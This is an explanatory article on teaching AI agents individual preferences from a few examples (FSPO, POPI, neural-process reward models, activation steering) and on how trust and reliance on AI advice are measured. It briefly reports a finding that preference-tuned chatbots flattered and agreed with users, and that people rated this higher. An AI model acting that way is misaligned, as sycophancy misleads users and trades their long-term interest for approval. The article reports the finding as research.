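# Teaching an AI agent your preferences with a few examples, and whether user control changes how much people rely on it

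## What preference training is, and how trust and reliance are measured

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as searching, filling in forms and paying. Suppose a traveller asks one to book the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Boston. The agent buys a €410 ticket with a layover that adds eleven hours to the trip, although a nonstop flight costs €560. It followed the instruction, but the traveller would happily have paid €150 more to avoid a night in an airport. The traveller never said so, and nothing in the agent's training covered this person's preference.

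User-level steering means changing how an AI system behaves for one person, through that person's own input and without the developer retraining it for everyone. Steerability is how far, and how reliably, the system's behaviour follows what the user specified. In few-shot preference training, which is one form of steering, the user supplies a few choices, ratings or demonstrations, and software either places them in the model's prompt or uses them to update the model. This raises a technical question, whether so few examples can convey what a person wants, and a psychological one, whether people trust a system more and follow it more often when they have helped shape it, or merely believe they have.

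### Training on everybody's preferences at once

Developers shape much of a language model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The two answers and the choice between them form a preference pair. Developers use many of these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores an output by how much people will probably like it, and then adjust the language model until its outputs earn high scores. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes the usual target as one global objective for all users. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that the "human preferences" used here are the annotators' judgments, and that most end users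 have little say in the models' design.

A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 usually connects scores to choices. If option A has score a and option B has score b, the predicted probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. With scores of 2 and 1, it is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

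If 100 travellers choose between the two tickets and 60 take the cheap one, the reward model that best fits these choices predicts a 60% chance of choosing the cheap ticket. By the formula, that is a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A system that simply maximises the score books the cheap ticket for all 100 travellers, including the 40 who chose the other one. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which reduces this effect, though often not by much. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a starting model that was indifferent between the tickets, the trained system still picks the cheap one 98% of the time.

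More data will not fix this, because the gap would still be 0.41 with a million travellers. Randomising does not help either. An agent that books the cheap ticket for a random 60% of customers and the nonstop for the rest satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of them, fewer than the 60% it would satisfy by always booking the cheap ticket. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) recommends sampling where variety is the aim, as in creative work. To satisfy more than 60%, the agent needs some information about the individual customer.

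The pooled score also doesn't show how much people care. The same gap of 0.41 would result if all 100 travellers were nearly indifferent and each picked the cheap ticket six times in ten. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that a pairwise comparison leaves out the annotator's reasons, the strength of the preference, and whether the annotator was thinking of personal taste or the public good. For flights, strength could matter most. If the 60 would barely notice paying €150 more and the 40 would be miserable in the airport, the nonstop is arguably the better single policy, but no number of yes-or-no comparisons from these travellers would show that.

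In pooled training, averaging preferences across users causes problems mostly when a user doesn't state a preference. A reward model scores an answer together with the request, so a traveller who writes "no long layovers" changes the scores. But people leave out a lot of what they want, often because they don't think of it until they get the wrong ticket. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) starts from the premise that one aggregate is insufficient when users disagree systematically, and examines when data from differing users are enough to find the best recommendation for each.

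### What a user can show, and what a user can say

Two preference pairs can give a range for how much a traveller values an hour. If the traveller takes the €560 nonstop over the €410 ticket with eleven extra hours, an hour is worth at least about €14 to them, since 150 / 11 ≈ 13.6. If they then take the €410 layover ticket over a €760 nonstop, an hour is worth less than about €32.

That reasoning assumes the traveller was weighing time against money. Perhaps they disliked the airline, or the cheap flight left at five in the morning. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so ten choices can distinguish at most 1,024 kinds of traveller. The model has to fill in the rest from assumptions about what people are usually like.

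A demonstration, in which the user performs the task and the system looks for the pattern, carries more information. In *PREDICT*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2024) gave a language model five examples from each of several simulated users. In one task, users moved around a small grid collecting objects of the colours and shapes they liked, along with any objects they had no feelings about that lay on the shortest path. The text description the model received did not let it tell which objects a user liked and which were just on the way. Real behaviour is often ambiguous in the same way, since someone who always flies from the nearest airport may do so because it is close, not because they like it.

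When users edit an assistant's drafts, they produce examples of their preferences without being asked. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues argue in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* that people rarely compare answers side by side in ordinary use, because an assistant gives one answer and the user fixes it. In their example, an agent summarises an article about farming in a paragraph, and the user breaks the paragraph into bullet points and cuts words. This feedback takes no extra effort, since the user would have made the edits anyway. But it is ambiguous, because the edits don't show whether the user always wants bullet points or only wants them in summaries of encyclopedia articles.

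Written instructions avoid some of this guesswork. A user can write "never book a layover over three hours unless it saves €300", which would be hard to infer from ten choices, but only if they know the rule and think to write it. A slider from "cheapest" to "most comfortable" lets users show how much they value comfort over price without putting it into words. But the designer chose what the slider measures, so it doesn't help a traveller who cares mainly about which airline they fly.

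Instructions and sliders collect stated preferences, which are what people say they want, while choices, demonstrations and edits collect revealed preferences, which are what people's behaviour implies they want. These can conflict. For example, a traveller may say that only price matters and then pay more for a nonstop flight three times in a row. Someone then has to decide which evidence the agent should follow.

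### Measuring trust and reliance

Whether a traveller trusts a booking agent is separate from whether they accept its bookings. Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is behaviour: choosing to use a system, delegating to it or following its recommendation. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard reference, treats trust as the attitude that guides reliance, so people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't. Neither high trust nor high reliance is good in itself. Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one.

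Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people accept good AI advice and reject bad advice. They warn against inferring this from trust scores, because a person may greatly trust a system that simply agrees with them. Counting how often a person's final answer matches the AI's is also not enough, since the person might have given that answer alone. Most of the experiments therefore have participants answer, see the AI's advice, and then answer again.

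The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switches to the AI's answer. Suppose someone answers 50 two-option questions, initially disagrees with the AI on 20, and switches on 9 of those. The switch rate is 9/20, or 45%. Suppose the AI was right on 12 of the 20 and wrong on 8, and the participant switched on 6 of the 12 and 3 of the 8. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) would put over-reliance at 3/8, or about 38%, because it divides by the disagreements in which the AI was wrong. Raees and Papangelis divide by all the disagreements, which gives 3/20, or 15%. Over-reliance figures from different papers are therefore not directly comparable unless they use the same denominator.

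For answers on a scale, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

A dermatologist places a skin lesion at 30 on a scale from 0, definitely benign, to 100, definitely malignant. The AI places it at 80, and the dermatologist moves to 45. The weight of advice is (45 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 0.3. Zero means that the doctor ignored the advice, 1 means that the doctor adopted it outright, and a negative value means that the doctor moved away from it. (The appendix of Raees and Papangelis prints this fraction upside down, which would turn 0.3 into 3.3.)

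These measures suit diagnosis, where a lesion is either malignant or not, better than flight booking, where the right choice depends on what the traveller wants. Researchers therefore need some independent evidence of the traveller's preferences before they can say that the traveller over-relies on a preference-trained agent. Switch rate and weight of advice don't require that evidence, but they also don't measure whether following the agent was a good idea.

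### How well trust predicts reliance

Two recent experiments seem to give very different answers. In one, Srinivasan and Thomason had 60 laypeople answer science questions and 20 doctors make diagnoses, 30 problems each, with advice from a simulated AI. After every problem, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers then grouped the disagreements by the participant's latest trust rating, computed the switch rate at each rating, and correlated that rate with trust. The correlation ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across the three versions of the experiment. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

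Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions before and after seeing AI advice, which was correct for 19 of the images. Trust, measured once after the task with a five-item questionnaire, explained 5.8% of the variance in weight of advice. The paper also reports that trust explained 24.1% of the variance in how often doctors adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer, and 21% of the variance in how often they kept their own answer when the advice was wrong. These two figures appear to be correlations printed as shares of variance, because the test statistics reported with them imply about 6% and 4%.

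The contrast is partly due to different units. Explaining 5.8% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24, which is the figure to compare with 0.80 to 0.95.

Most of the rest probably comes from grouping. If the chance of switching rises steadily with trust, from 20% at a rating of 0 to 70% at a rating of 10, then with enough data the average decisions at each rating fall almost on a straight line, and the correlation is close to 1. But a single decision is a yes or a no, and a person with a trust rating of 7 switches only 55% of the time. If ratings centre on 5 with a standard deviation of 2.5, the correlation between ratings and single decisions is about 0.25, and trust explains about 6% of the variance. Both correlations describe the same behaviour, but the first is higher because averaging removes everything else that makes one decision differ from the next.

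That 6% is close to the dermatologists' figure partly by luck, because Küper and colleagues compared people's overall behaviour, not single decisions. The general point still holds, and there are more extreme examples. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, an article on cause and effect in epidemiology, contains an invented data set in which two variables correlate at 0.998 across group averages but at −0.07 across individuals.

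The experiments also differed in other ways. Srinivasan and Thomason measured trust just before each new decision, when participants had recent evidence of how well the AI was performing. The dermatologists did not learn which recommendations had been correct until the end. They also rarely changed their answers. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was initially wrong and the AI was right, but the dermatologist switched to the correct answer in only 139 of them, so there was little change in behaviour for trust to predict.

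The lower figure is the better guide to whether a particular person who says they trust a system will follow it. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the research and found that the correlation across people was on average "quite low". It also found that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found no sign that military aviators' stated trust predicted their use of automation in a simulator, although a study of only 17 aviators could easily have missed a correlation of 0.24. The kind of task and the mental workload did predict their use of it. So if an experiment shows that control over an agent raises trust ratings, but measures nothing else, it is still quite unclear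 whether anyone would accept more of the agent's bookings.

### Kinds of control

User control can mean outcome control or process control. Outcome control is the ability to change or overrule what the system produces, such as by cancelling the agent's booking or swapping it for another. A confirmation button offers this kind of control. Process control is the ability to influence how the system is built or trained. Few-shot preference training offers process control, for example by using a traveller's past choices to teach the agent how to weigh layovers. Even a little outcome control, such as permission to adjust an algorithm's forecast slightly, can make people more willing to use the algorithm.

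Participants in the two advice experiments always made the final decision, so they all had full outcome control, and none of them helped train the AI. Comparing them with one another therefore can't show what adding control would do. The aviator data offer at most a hint of its effect. Ranes and colleagues distinguished automation that aviators switched on unprompted from automation they accepted after a prompt, and unprompted activation was more strongly linked to how long the automation stayed on. But the aviators chose when to do each, and they may have switched it on unprompted when they expected to need it longest.

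Perceived control, meaning how much influence users believe they have, can also differ from actual control. A slider that has no effect can make users feel in control, while an agent that learns from cancelled bookings without telling them gives them actual control they may never notice. To find out which of the two matters, researchers have to vary them separately and ask users about their control over the particular system. Küper and colleagues instead measured how much mastery dermatologists felt over technology in general, which predicted neither their trust in the AI nor their reliance on it.

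## Training a model to infer a user's preferences from a few comparisons

Suppose an assistant is trying to work out whether a user likes short answers or long ones. It starts out treating both as equally likely, and it assumes that people pick the answer that fits their taste 80% of the time. The user compares three pairs of answers and picks the short one each time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this user likes short answers is now

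0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.512 / 0.520 ≈ 98.5%

If the user picks short twice and long once, the probability is 0.128 / 0.160, or 80%. A single short choice would give the same figure, because the long choice cancels one of the short ones.

Three choices are this informative only because of strong assumptions built into the assistant beforehand. If nine users in ten liked long answers, the same three short choices would bring the probability that this user prefers short ones to about 88%. If instead people followed their taste only 60% of the time, it would be 77%. The calculation also assumes that length is the feature that matters. Few-shot preference training mostly learns such assumptions from other people's choices, so that each new user has to make only a few.

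The 80% figure is close to how consistently people judge the same options. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, had 530 people both rate and rank the same four chatbots. The correlation between the two orderings was 0.57, so a person's ratings and rankings agreed on about 79% of pairs, ignoring ties.

### How FSPO works

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) introduces few-shot preference optimization, which trains a language model to infer a user's tastes from a few preference pairs. It is a form of meta-learning, in which a system trains on many small tasks, here one per user, so that it can learn a new one quickly.

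In each training step, the software picks a user and puts a few of that user's preference pairs in the model's prompt. It then adds a question from another of the user's pairs and trains the model to favour the answer that user preferred. In one illustration, a user has preferred taking the kids to a museum over going on a bar crawl, and the new question asks for a five-day trip to Mexico. Training makes the model more likely to suggest a family trip to the Riviera Maya and less likely to suggest nightlife in Cancún. The next user may want the opposite, so the model has to use the examples in the prompt to do well and can't just memorise which answer is better.

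The model's weights stay fixed after training. A new user labels a few pairs, and the software includes the labeled pairs in the prompt for each request.

The training objective depends on how far the model separates the chosen answer from the rejected one. Let π be the probability the model gives an answer when it sees the user's examples, and π₀ the probability under the starting model. The gap is

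h = log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))

and the training loss is (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a number the developer sets. With β = 0.1, the target gap is 5. To reach it, training must multiply the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by e⁵, or about 148. That is less drastic than it sounds, since it is spread over every word of an answer that may run to 250 words.

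This loss is called identity preference optimization (IPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO), a better-known relative, keeps rewarding a wider gap instead of stopping at a target. Neither needs a separate reward model, because the scores come from the language model's own probabilities. FSPO works with either, and the choice made little difference in Singh and colleagues' tests.

Another version of the model first writes a description of the user, then answers using that description. This step is called user description rationalization, or RAT. During training, the model drafts descriptions from a user's choices, and the software rewards drafts that are close in meaning to the true description.

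The only worked example in the paper is less impressive than the scores below. The actual user is a 53-year-old travel blogger in North America who loves spontaneous adventures, cares about financial security and likes dark humour. The model inferred a thoughtful, empathetic, nature-loving person who values human connection over possessions, so it recommended volunteering in community gardens and nature reserves. Some of that fits the user, but it would also fit many other people.

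### Where the users came from

This training needs data from many people who have each labelled many pairs. Singh and colleagues found no public dataset of that kind for everyday questions, so they used language models to generate about 1.38 million examples across three tasks.

In Reviews, the model writes reviews of films, shows and books for users who prefer reviews that are positive or negative, and concise or verbose. In ELIX, short for "Explain Like I'm X", the model explains topics to users with different levels of education. The easy version has five levels, from elementary school to expert, and the hard version has 550 users whose expertise varies by subject. Roleplay, the most ambitious task, has 1,500 invented people, each built from an age, a gender and a place, who ask general questions such as what to do this weekend in San Francisco.

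Asking a model for varied answers produced little variety. At the normal sampling temperature, pairs of answers to the same Roleplay question had an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical in meaning. The researchers therefore had models list different viewpoints on a question and then write an answer for each. When several models did this, the similarity fell to 0.71.

The invented people also had to have consistent preferences. A short description might not mention food, so the labelling model, GPT-4o, could have the same person prefer vegan cakes in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. When a description didn't settle a comparison, the software picked a winner at random and added a sentence to the description that would justify the same choice next time. The team had GPT-4o judge every pair in both orders and discarded pairs where its choice depended on the order.

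This reduced the uncertainty in the labels, perhaps too much, from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, which is roughly the change from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split. A single choice by someone who follows their taste 97% of the time is as informative as two and a half choices by someone who follows it 80% of the time. A model trained on such consistent users may therefore give too much weight to one choice by a real person, who may just have been in a different mood.

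### Results with synthetic users

Singh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a very small model by 2026 standards. GPT-4o then used each synthetic user's description to pick the answer that suited the user better. The figures below are win rates against the original, unpersonalised model, so 50% means no improvement. The Reviews figures use eight examples per user.

| Method | Reviews, familiar users | Reviews, new combinations | ELIX easy | ELIX hard | Roleplay |
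|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 69.1% | 59.1% | 92.4% | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| Training to imitate chosen answers | 65.6% | 70.7% | 91.2% | 82.9% | 62.8% |
| FSPO | 80.4% | 73.6% | 97.8% | 91.8% | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | 92.3% | 84.6% | not reported | not reported | 90.3% |

FSPO beat the alternatives on every task. Having the model write a description of the user first helped a lot, and on Roleplay this nearly matched the 90.9% that the original model reached when given the user's true description.

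The "new combinations" are users who mix two tastes that the model was trained on separately, such as concise and negative. A response can win for matching a user's tastes and still get the subject wrong. In one printed sample, the model was asked for a verbose, negative review of *The Dark Knight* and wrote a long, savage review of a different film, *The Dark Knight Rises*.

On Roleplay, FSPO's win rate rose with the number of examples, from 65.7% with one to 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. The researchers also trained a model with ordinary IPO, which they describe elsewhere as a population-based method, and it won 72.4% of comparisons. So with four examples or fewer, FSPO did no better than training on everybody's preferences at once. Ordinary IPO also achieved about two thirds of the improvement over the original model that FSPO achieved with eight examples, without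 using any information about the individual.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, trained the same small model on the same three datasets, with raw examples in the prompt much as in FSPO. Their version did about as well on Reviews, at 89.5%, but reached only 56.1% on the ELIX data and 38.7% on Roleplay, which is worse than no personalisation. It wasn't an exact replication, because they used DPO and 20,000 training examples per dataset, whereas the full Roleplay training set has 362,000. Having less data probably explains part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it, since FSPO still won 70.1% on Roleplay with a tenth of the data per user. The method seems more fragile than the table suggests.

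### Results with real people

Singh and colleagues then recruited 50 people through Prolific, a site for finding study participants. Each person labelled nine preference pairs, then answered eleven new questions by choosing between an FSPO answer and one from an unpersonalised model. FSPO won 68.2% of the comparisons with the original model and 72.3% of those with a model fine-tuned on varied answers from the synthetic dataset. The researchers matched the answers for length, layout and number of viewpoints so that these wouldn't sway people's choices.

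The win rate near 70% is a real effect, although smaller than the 82.6% from synthetic users on the same task. The reported p-value, about 6 in a billion, comes from a test that treats every comparison as independent, even though each person made eleven. A correct test would give a larger p-value, but the result would probably still be statistically significant.

The bigger problem is that this study did not compare FSPO with a model trained on pooled preferences with IPO or DPO. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether people liked the answers because they were personalized or because preference training makes answers better for most people.

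Kirk and colleagues did make this comparison, with a different method. For a dataset called PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated chatbot answers in 2023. The researchers used the ratings to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One learned from everyone's ratings together, and the other also learned ten extra input vectors for each person. Two years later, 530 of the participants returned to talk to both versions, as well as to the original model and a model with a description of them in its prompt, without knowing which was which.

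After the first answer, people chose the personalised version 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the prompted one 17.7%. Converting the statistical model's odds into head-to-head win rates makes these results easier to compare with FSPO's. The personalised version would beat the original about 59% of the time, and the pooled version would beat the original about 57% of the time. The personalised version would beat the pooled one only about 53% of the time, a borderline statistically significant difference.

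This does not refute FSPO, because the method in PRISM-X learns vectors only for people in the training data and gives everyone else a generic one, so it can't infer a newcomer's tastes from a few pairs. The training ratings were also two years old, although 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they had written down in 2023 still held. People may also disagree less about how a chatbot should discuss a controversial subject than about how to spend a weekend. Still, PRISM-X is the best direct evidence from real users, and it suggests that most of the benefit comes from preferences people share.

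It also shows that people choosing between answers reward traits they may not want in the long run. Both fine-tuned versions flattered users, agreed with them, and acted like a friend more than the other versions did. Participants rated answers with these traits higher, even after adjusting for length.

By contrast, in another test on real data, FSPO predicted which answer a person had preferred in 82.8% of held-out PRISM choices, against 61.7% for population-based IPO. That is surprisingly high, given that people's own ratings and rankings agreed on only about 79% of pairs, but those were different pairs and may have been harder. Predicting a recorded choice is also easier than writing something new that the person will like. In Chen and colleagues' Roleplay experiment, the FSPO-style model favored the right answer more strongly than the original model did in 65% of cases, but it still wrote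 worse answers.

### How well synthetic users stand in for people

Kirk and colleagues also repeated their experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant, based on that person's demographics, values and stated preferences. Averaged over all participants, the simulated scores for the four chatbots correlated with the human scores at 0.98 when the simulated users held their own conversations.

The simulated user was poor at predicting individuals' preferences. It picked the same favourite as the real person 32.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even with access to the person's actual conversations, it matched their favourite only 40.1% of the time. When people both rated and ranked the options themselves, the two methods gave the same favourite 68.8% of the time.

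The simulated users also resembled each other much more than real people do. They steered towards safe topics such as remote work and universal basic income, while only real people brought up abortion or Israel and Palestine. The order of the chatbots heavily influenced the simulated users' rankings. Those who held their own conversations ranked the chatbot in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the one in the last position best 7.2% of the time.

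FSPO avoids some of these problems by judging each pair in both orders, which deals with the position effect, and by adding random choices to the descriptions, which makes the invented people less stereotyped. But if synthetic users as a group are less varied than the public, a model trained on them will learn the wrong starting assumptions about people, much like an assistant that assumes nine in ten users prefer long answers. It would then need more examples from anyone unusual. The synthetic win rates are therefore better evidence of which method works best on average than of how well any method fits a particular person.

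### Turning choices into a hidden variable

FSPO keeps a user's choices as text, while an older approach, *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023), compresses them into numbers. Its "users" were mostly groups, such as Americans of a given income or political outlook. A small separate network took a group's answers to a few survey questions and predicted its answers to others. The network trained on some groups and then had to adapt to new ones, as FSPO does with individuals. It matched opinions better than the strongest alternative by an average of 7.1% for 22 US groups and 8.4% for 14 countries. But the surveys were multiple-choice, so the network only had to predict percentages, not write text.

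*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) brings the idea closer to how developers train chatbots. It uses a neural process, a network that learns to make predictions from any number of observations. An encoder converts each preference pair into a list of numbers, and another network turns the average of these lists into a hidden variable z that represents the user. The reward model scores an answer y as r(y, z) instead of r(y), so the same answer can score high for one user and low for another. The method then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to these personal scores.

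Training resembles FSPO's. The software splits one user's pairs into two sets, computes z from the first and adjusts the networks to predict the second. To personalise the language model itself, another network turns the user's pairs into multipliers that rescale some of the model's internal values. This is related to activation steering, which adds a direction to those values.

In a toy test, Kobalczyk and colleagues simulated two kinds of user who disagreed on half of all pairs. With no examples, the reward model predicted 75.2% of choices correctly, about what one can get by knowing where the two kinds agree and guessing on the rest. One example raised this to 80.0%, three to 88.2%, five to 93.6% and ten to 97.2%. These users never made mistakes, so a single pair on which the two kinds disagree shows which kind a user is. An ideal reasoner would therefore have reached 87.5% after one example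 and about 97% after three, whereas the reward model needed ten examples to reach 97%.

Another experiment used text, with simulated users who each cared only about helpfulness or only about honesty. On pairs of answers where the two criteria conflicted, a pooled reward model was right 50% of the time. With ten examples, the new model did almost as well as reward models specialised for each type of user.

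Their most useful result concerns which examples to collect. If the more helpful answer is also the more honest one, both kinds of user pick it, and the choice reveals nothing about which kind this is. When helpfulness and honesty scores have a correlation of ρ, the best possible guess from one choice is wrong with probability

1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / (2π)

With ρ = −1, the criteria always conflict and the error is zero. The error rises to 25% at ρ = 0, about 37% at ρ = 0.7, and 50% at ρ = 1, the same as flipping a coin. The assistant in the opening example would have to guess whether the user preferred brevity or accuracy if the short answers were also the more accurate ones.

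Later work has tried to fix weaknesses in this approach. For example, a simple averaging encoder gives the same result for three identical choices as for one, so it can't distinguish 80% confidence after one choice from 98.5% after three. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) represents each user as a bell curve instead of a point. It multiplies the curves from individual pairs, so the result narrows as evidence accumulates.

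A worse failure is that the reward model can learn to ignore z and predict what most people like. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests for this by reversing all of a user's choices to create an imaginary user with opposite tastes. If the model has learned to ignore z, z barely changes. The paper proposes using these imaginary users in training to keep their z values apart from those of the real users. *VISTA* (2026) applies the same remedy to a system that infers people's values from a few survey answers. It also refines z separately for each person, over 100 small optimisation steps, because a single encoder for everybody gives some people a poor first estimate.

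Researchers have also started to test on real people whose data the model wasn't trained on. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) splits 1,287 PRISM participants and 40 people who judged summaries of Reddit posts in half, trains a model on one half, and adapts it to the other half from a few examples.

### Readable summaries and thumbs-up data

A hidden variable is compact, but the user can't read it, so Chen and colleagues wanted something short that a person could check. In POPI, one model reads a user's examples and writes a summary of their preferences, and a second model answers questions with that summary in its prompt. The first model learns by trial and error, writing several summaries and being trained to favour those that best help the second model tell the user's chosen answers from the rejected ones.

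On the ELIX data, training shortened the summaries from about 536 tokens (word fragments) to 53, compared with 3,175 for the raw examples. For a user at a child's level, the summary described a preference for "child-centric language and simple definitions". With these summaries, an otherwise unchanged Llama model won 63.8% of comparisons, against 49.3% with the raw examples and 47.4% with summaries from an untrained summariser. Asking the untrained summariser to be brief didn't help, so the improvement came from the content of the summaries.

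Other models can use the summaries because they are plain text. Across eight other models, the summaries produced average win rates of 70.8% on ELIX and 79.9% on Reviews, but only 52.6% on Roleplay. On Roleplay, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with a summary than with no preference information, winning 37.6% of the time. With the raw examples in its prompt, it won 14.0%. Eight choices about unrelated subjects may reveal very little about what someone wants from the next answer, and a model that relies on them too heavily can give worse answers. When the second model was also trained, POPI reached 70.1% on Roleplay.

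All these methods need comparisons, while most apps collect only a thumbs-up or no feedback. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats everything a user has written as a thumbs-up and other people's writing as a thumbs-down. Other people write good headlines too, so penalizing all their writing would teach the model to avoid good writing. The method therefore estimates how much the user has in common with everyone else and subtracts that share from the negative signal. It beat several alternatives at tasks such as writing headlines and reviews in a user's style, but it trains a separate module for every user.

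### Whether this makes a model more steerable

Supporters give several reasons to expect few-shot training to make models more steerable, but a win rate doesn't measure steerability directly, since a model can win by giving better answers to everybody. A direct test would be to reverse a user's examples and check whether the answers reverse too. The Reviews task comes closest to this because its users want opposite things, and FSPO does well on it. But those preferences are about tone and length, which are among the easiest to detect.

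One advantage of FSPO is that the developer doesn't have to retrain the model for each user. This matters most for new users and for those who change their minds, since replacing an example takes effect with the next request. But training for each user can give better results. In *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a small module for each of 100 users and had the model favour words to which the personal version gave a much higher probability than the general one. For reviews, the overlap with what the user had written was 0.146 on a standard scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 when the software put relevant past writing in the prompt. Those users had the longest histories in the data, though, and this method couldn't serve somebody with only eight comparisons. FSPO also needs more computation for each request, because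 the model must process the user's examples again unless the developer stores a summary.

Picking one of two answers is also easy, but the user has to read both. The eight Roleplay pairs in Chen and colleagues' experiment total about 3,000 tokens, or roughly 2,300 words, which might take ten minutes to read. Fewer pairs would take less time, but four were not enough for FSPO to beat pooled training. Better-chosen pairs would help, and Kobalczyk and colleagues suggest having the system pick the ones that would reveal the most about the user's preferences. People do seem willing to make some effort. In Kirk and colleagues' survey, methods that ask users for ratings or stated preferences scored 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history.

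The most interesting argument for using examples is that they can convey preferences that are hard to put into words. FSPO's results seem to count against this, since the model did better when it first wrote a description of the user's preferences. That may only mean that a model can describe some preferences that the user can't. The synthetic experiments can't settle the question, because every synthetic user began as a written description, so a good enough description would always capture their preferences.

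In PRISM-X, the vectors learned from ratings did much better than written profiles, and Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors capture tastes people can't articulate. However, the models prompted with profiles also wrote shorter answers, which explains much of their poor performance, and they were small models that may make worse use of a profile than the best current ones. The pooled model, which used no information about the individual, beat the written profiles too. Learning each person's own tastes, whether or not they could have put them into words, added 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

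## Steering a chatbot's internal activations toward a user's preferences

People can set some simple preferences with a slider, without first writing a description or labelling examples. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) let people use one to set how cheap or luxurious a chatbot's suggestions should be. The slider changes numbers inside the model as it writes. The team, mostly at Google, released the paper in May 2025 and a revised version in November 2026, in which some of the results are weaker.

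### How activation steering works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. Texts that differ in one respect, such as luxury, often have activations that differ in a consistent direction. Activation steering adds a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model writes, without changing the model's weights.

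Researchers find the direction by running contrasting examples through the model. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes an early version of this method that used pairs of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", and a later one that averages over many examples. To find a direction for cost, one would subtract the average activations for budget suggestions from the average for luxury ones.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token. Two budget suggestions have activations (1, 3) and (3, 5), so their average is (2, 4). Two luxury suggestions have (5, 4) and (7, 6), which average (6, 5). The direction from budget to luxury is therefore v = (6, 5) − (2, 4) = (4, 1). Steering replaces the activations h with

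h + d × v

where d is the strength. If a neutral request for a restaurant gives h = (4, 4), then d = 0.5 moves it to (6, 4.5), and d = −0.5 moves it to (2, 3.5). Say the later layers pick a fancy restaurant over a diner with log-odds equal to the first number minus 4. The chance of a fancy restaurant is then 50% without steering, 88% with d = 0.5 and 12% with d = −0.5.

The second number also changed. If it tracks length, and the luxury examples were a little longer, then steering toward luxury also makes answers longer. With d = 3, the activations would be (16, 7), far from those in the examples, so the later layers might produce nonsense.

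Bo and colleagues used a variant of this. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to distinguish the two kinds of example, and used the classifier's weights as v. GPT-4o wrote the examples, 50 to 80 for each end of each preference. They used the same v for all users, so only d varies from person to person.

### Tests without users

The researchers steered models along five preferences: budget or luxury, touristy or hipster, suitable for kids or for adults, evening or morning, and Asian or American food. They tested each preference in five open models with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters, using 30 real questions about topics such as restaurants, trips and gifts.

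They measured the effect by comparing each answer with Yelp reviews. For cost, they scored each answer by its similarity to reviews of expensive places minus its similarity to reviews of cheap ones. In all five models, this score rose with d, almost linearly at moderate values.

Beyond a certain steering strength, the answers got worse. The team tracked this with perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. The usable range was about −10 to 10 for StableLM 2 1.6B and Qwen2.5 7B, and −30 to 30 for Mistral 7B and the two Gemma 2 models. Since 30 was the strongest setting they tried, the limit for those three may be higher. Nobody rated the quality of these answers. The researchers also cut them off at 100 tokens, so they would have missed any problems later in an answer.

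The Yelp score also measures how an answer sounds, which may not match what it recommends. When the researchers steered Mistral toward both adults and American food, it suggested the Slanted Door, a Vietnamese restaurant in San Francisco, for its "contemporary American dishes". The steering seems to have changed the description but not the recommendation.

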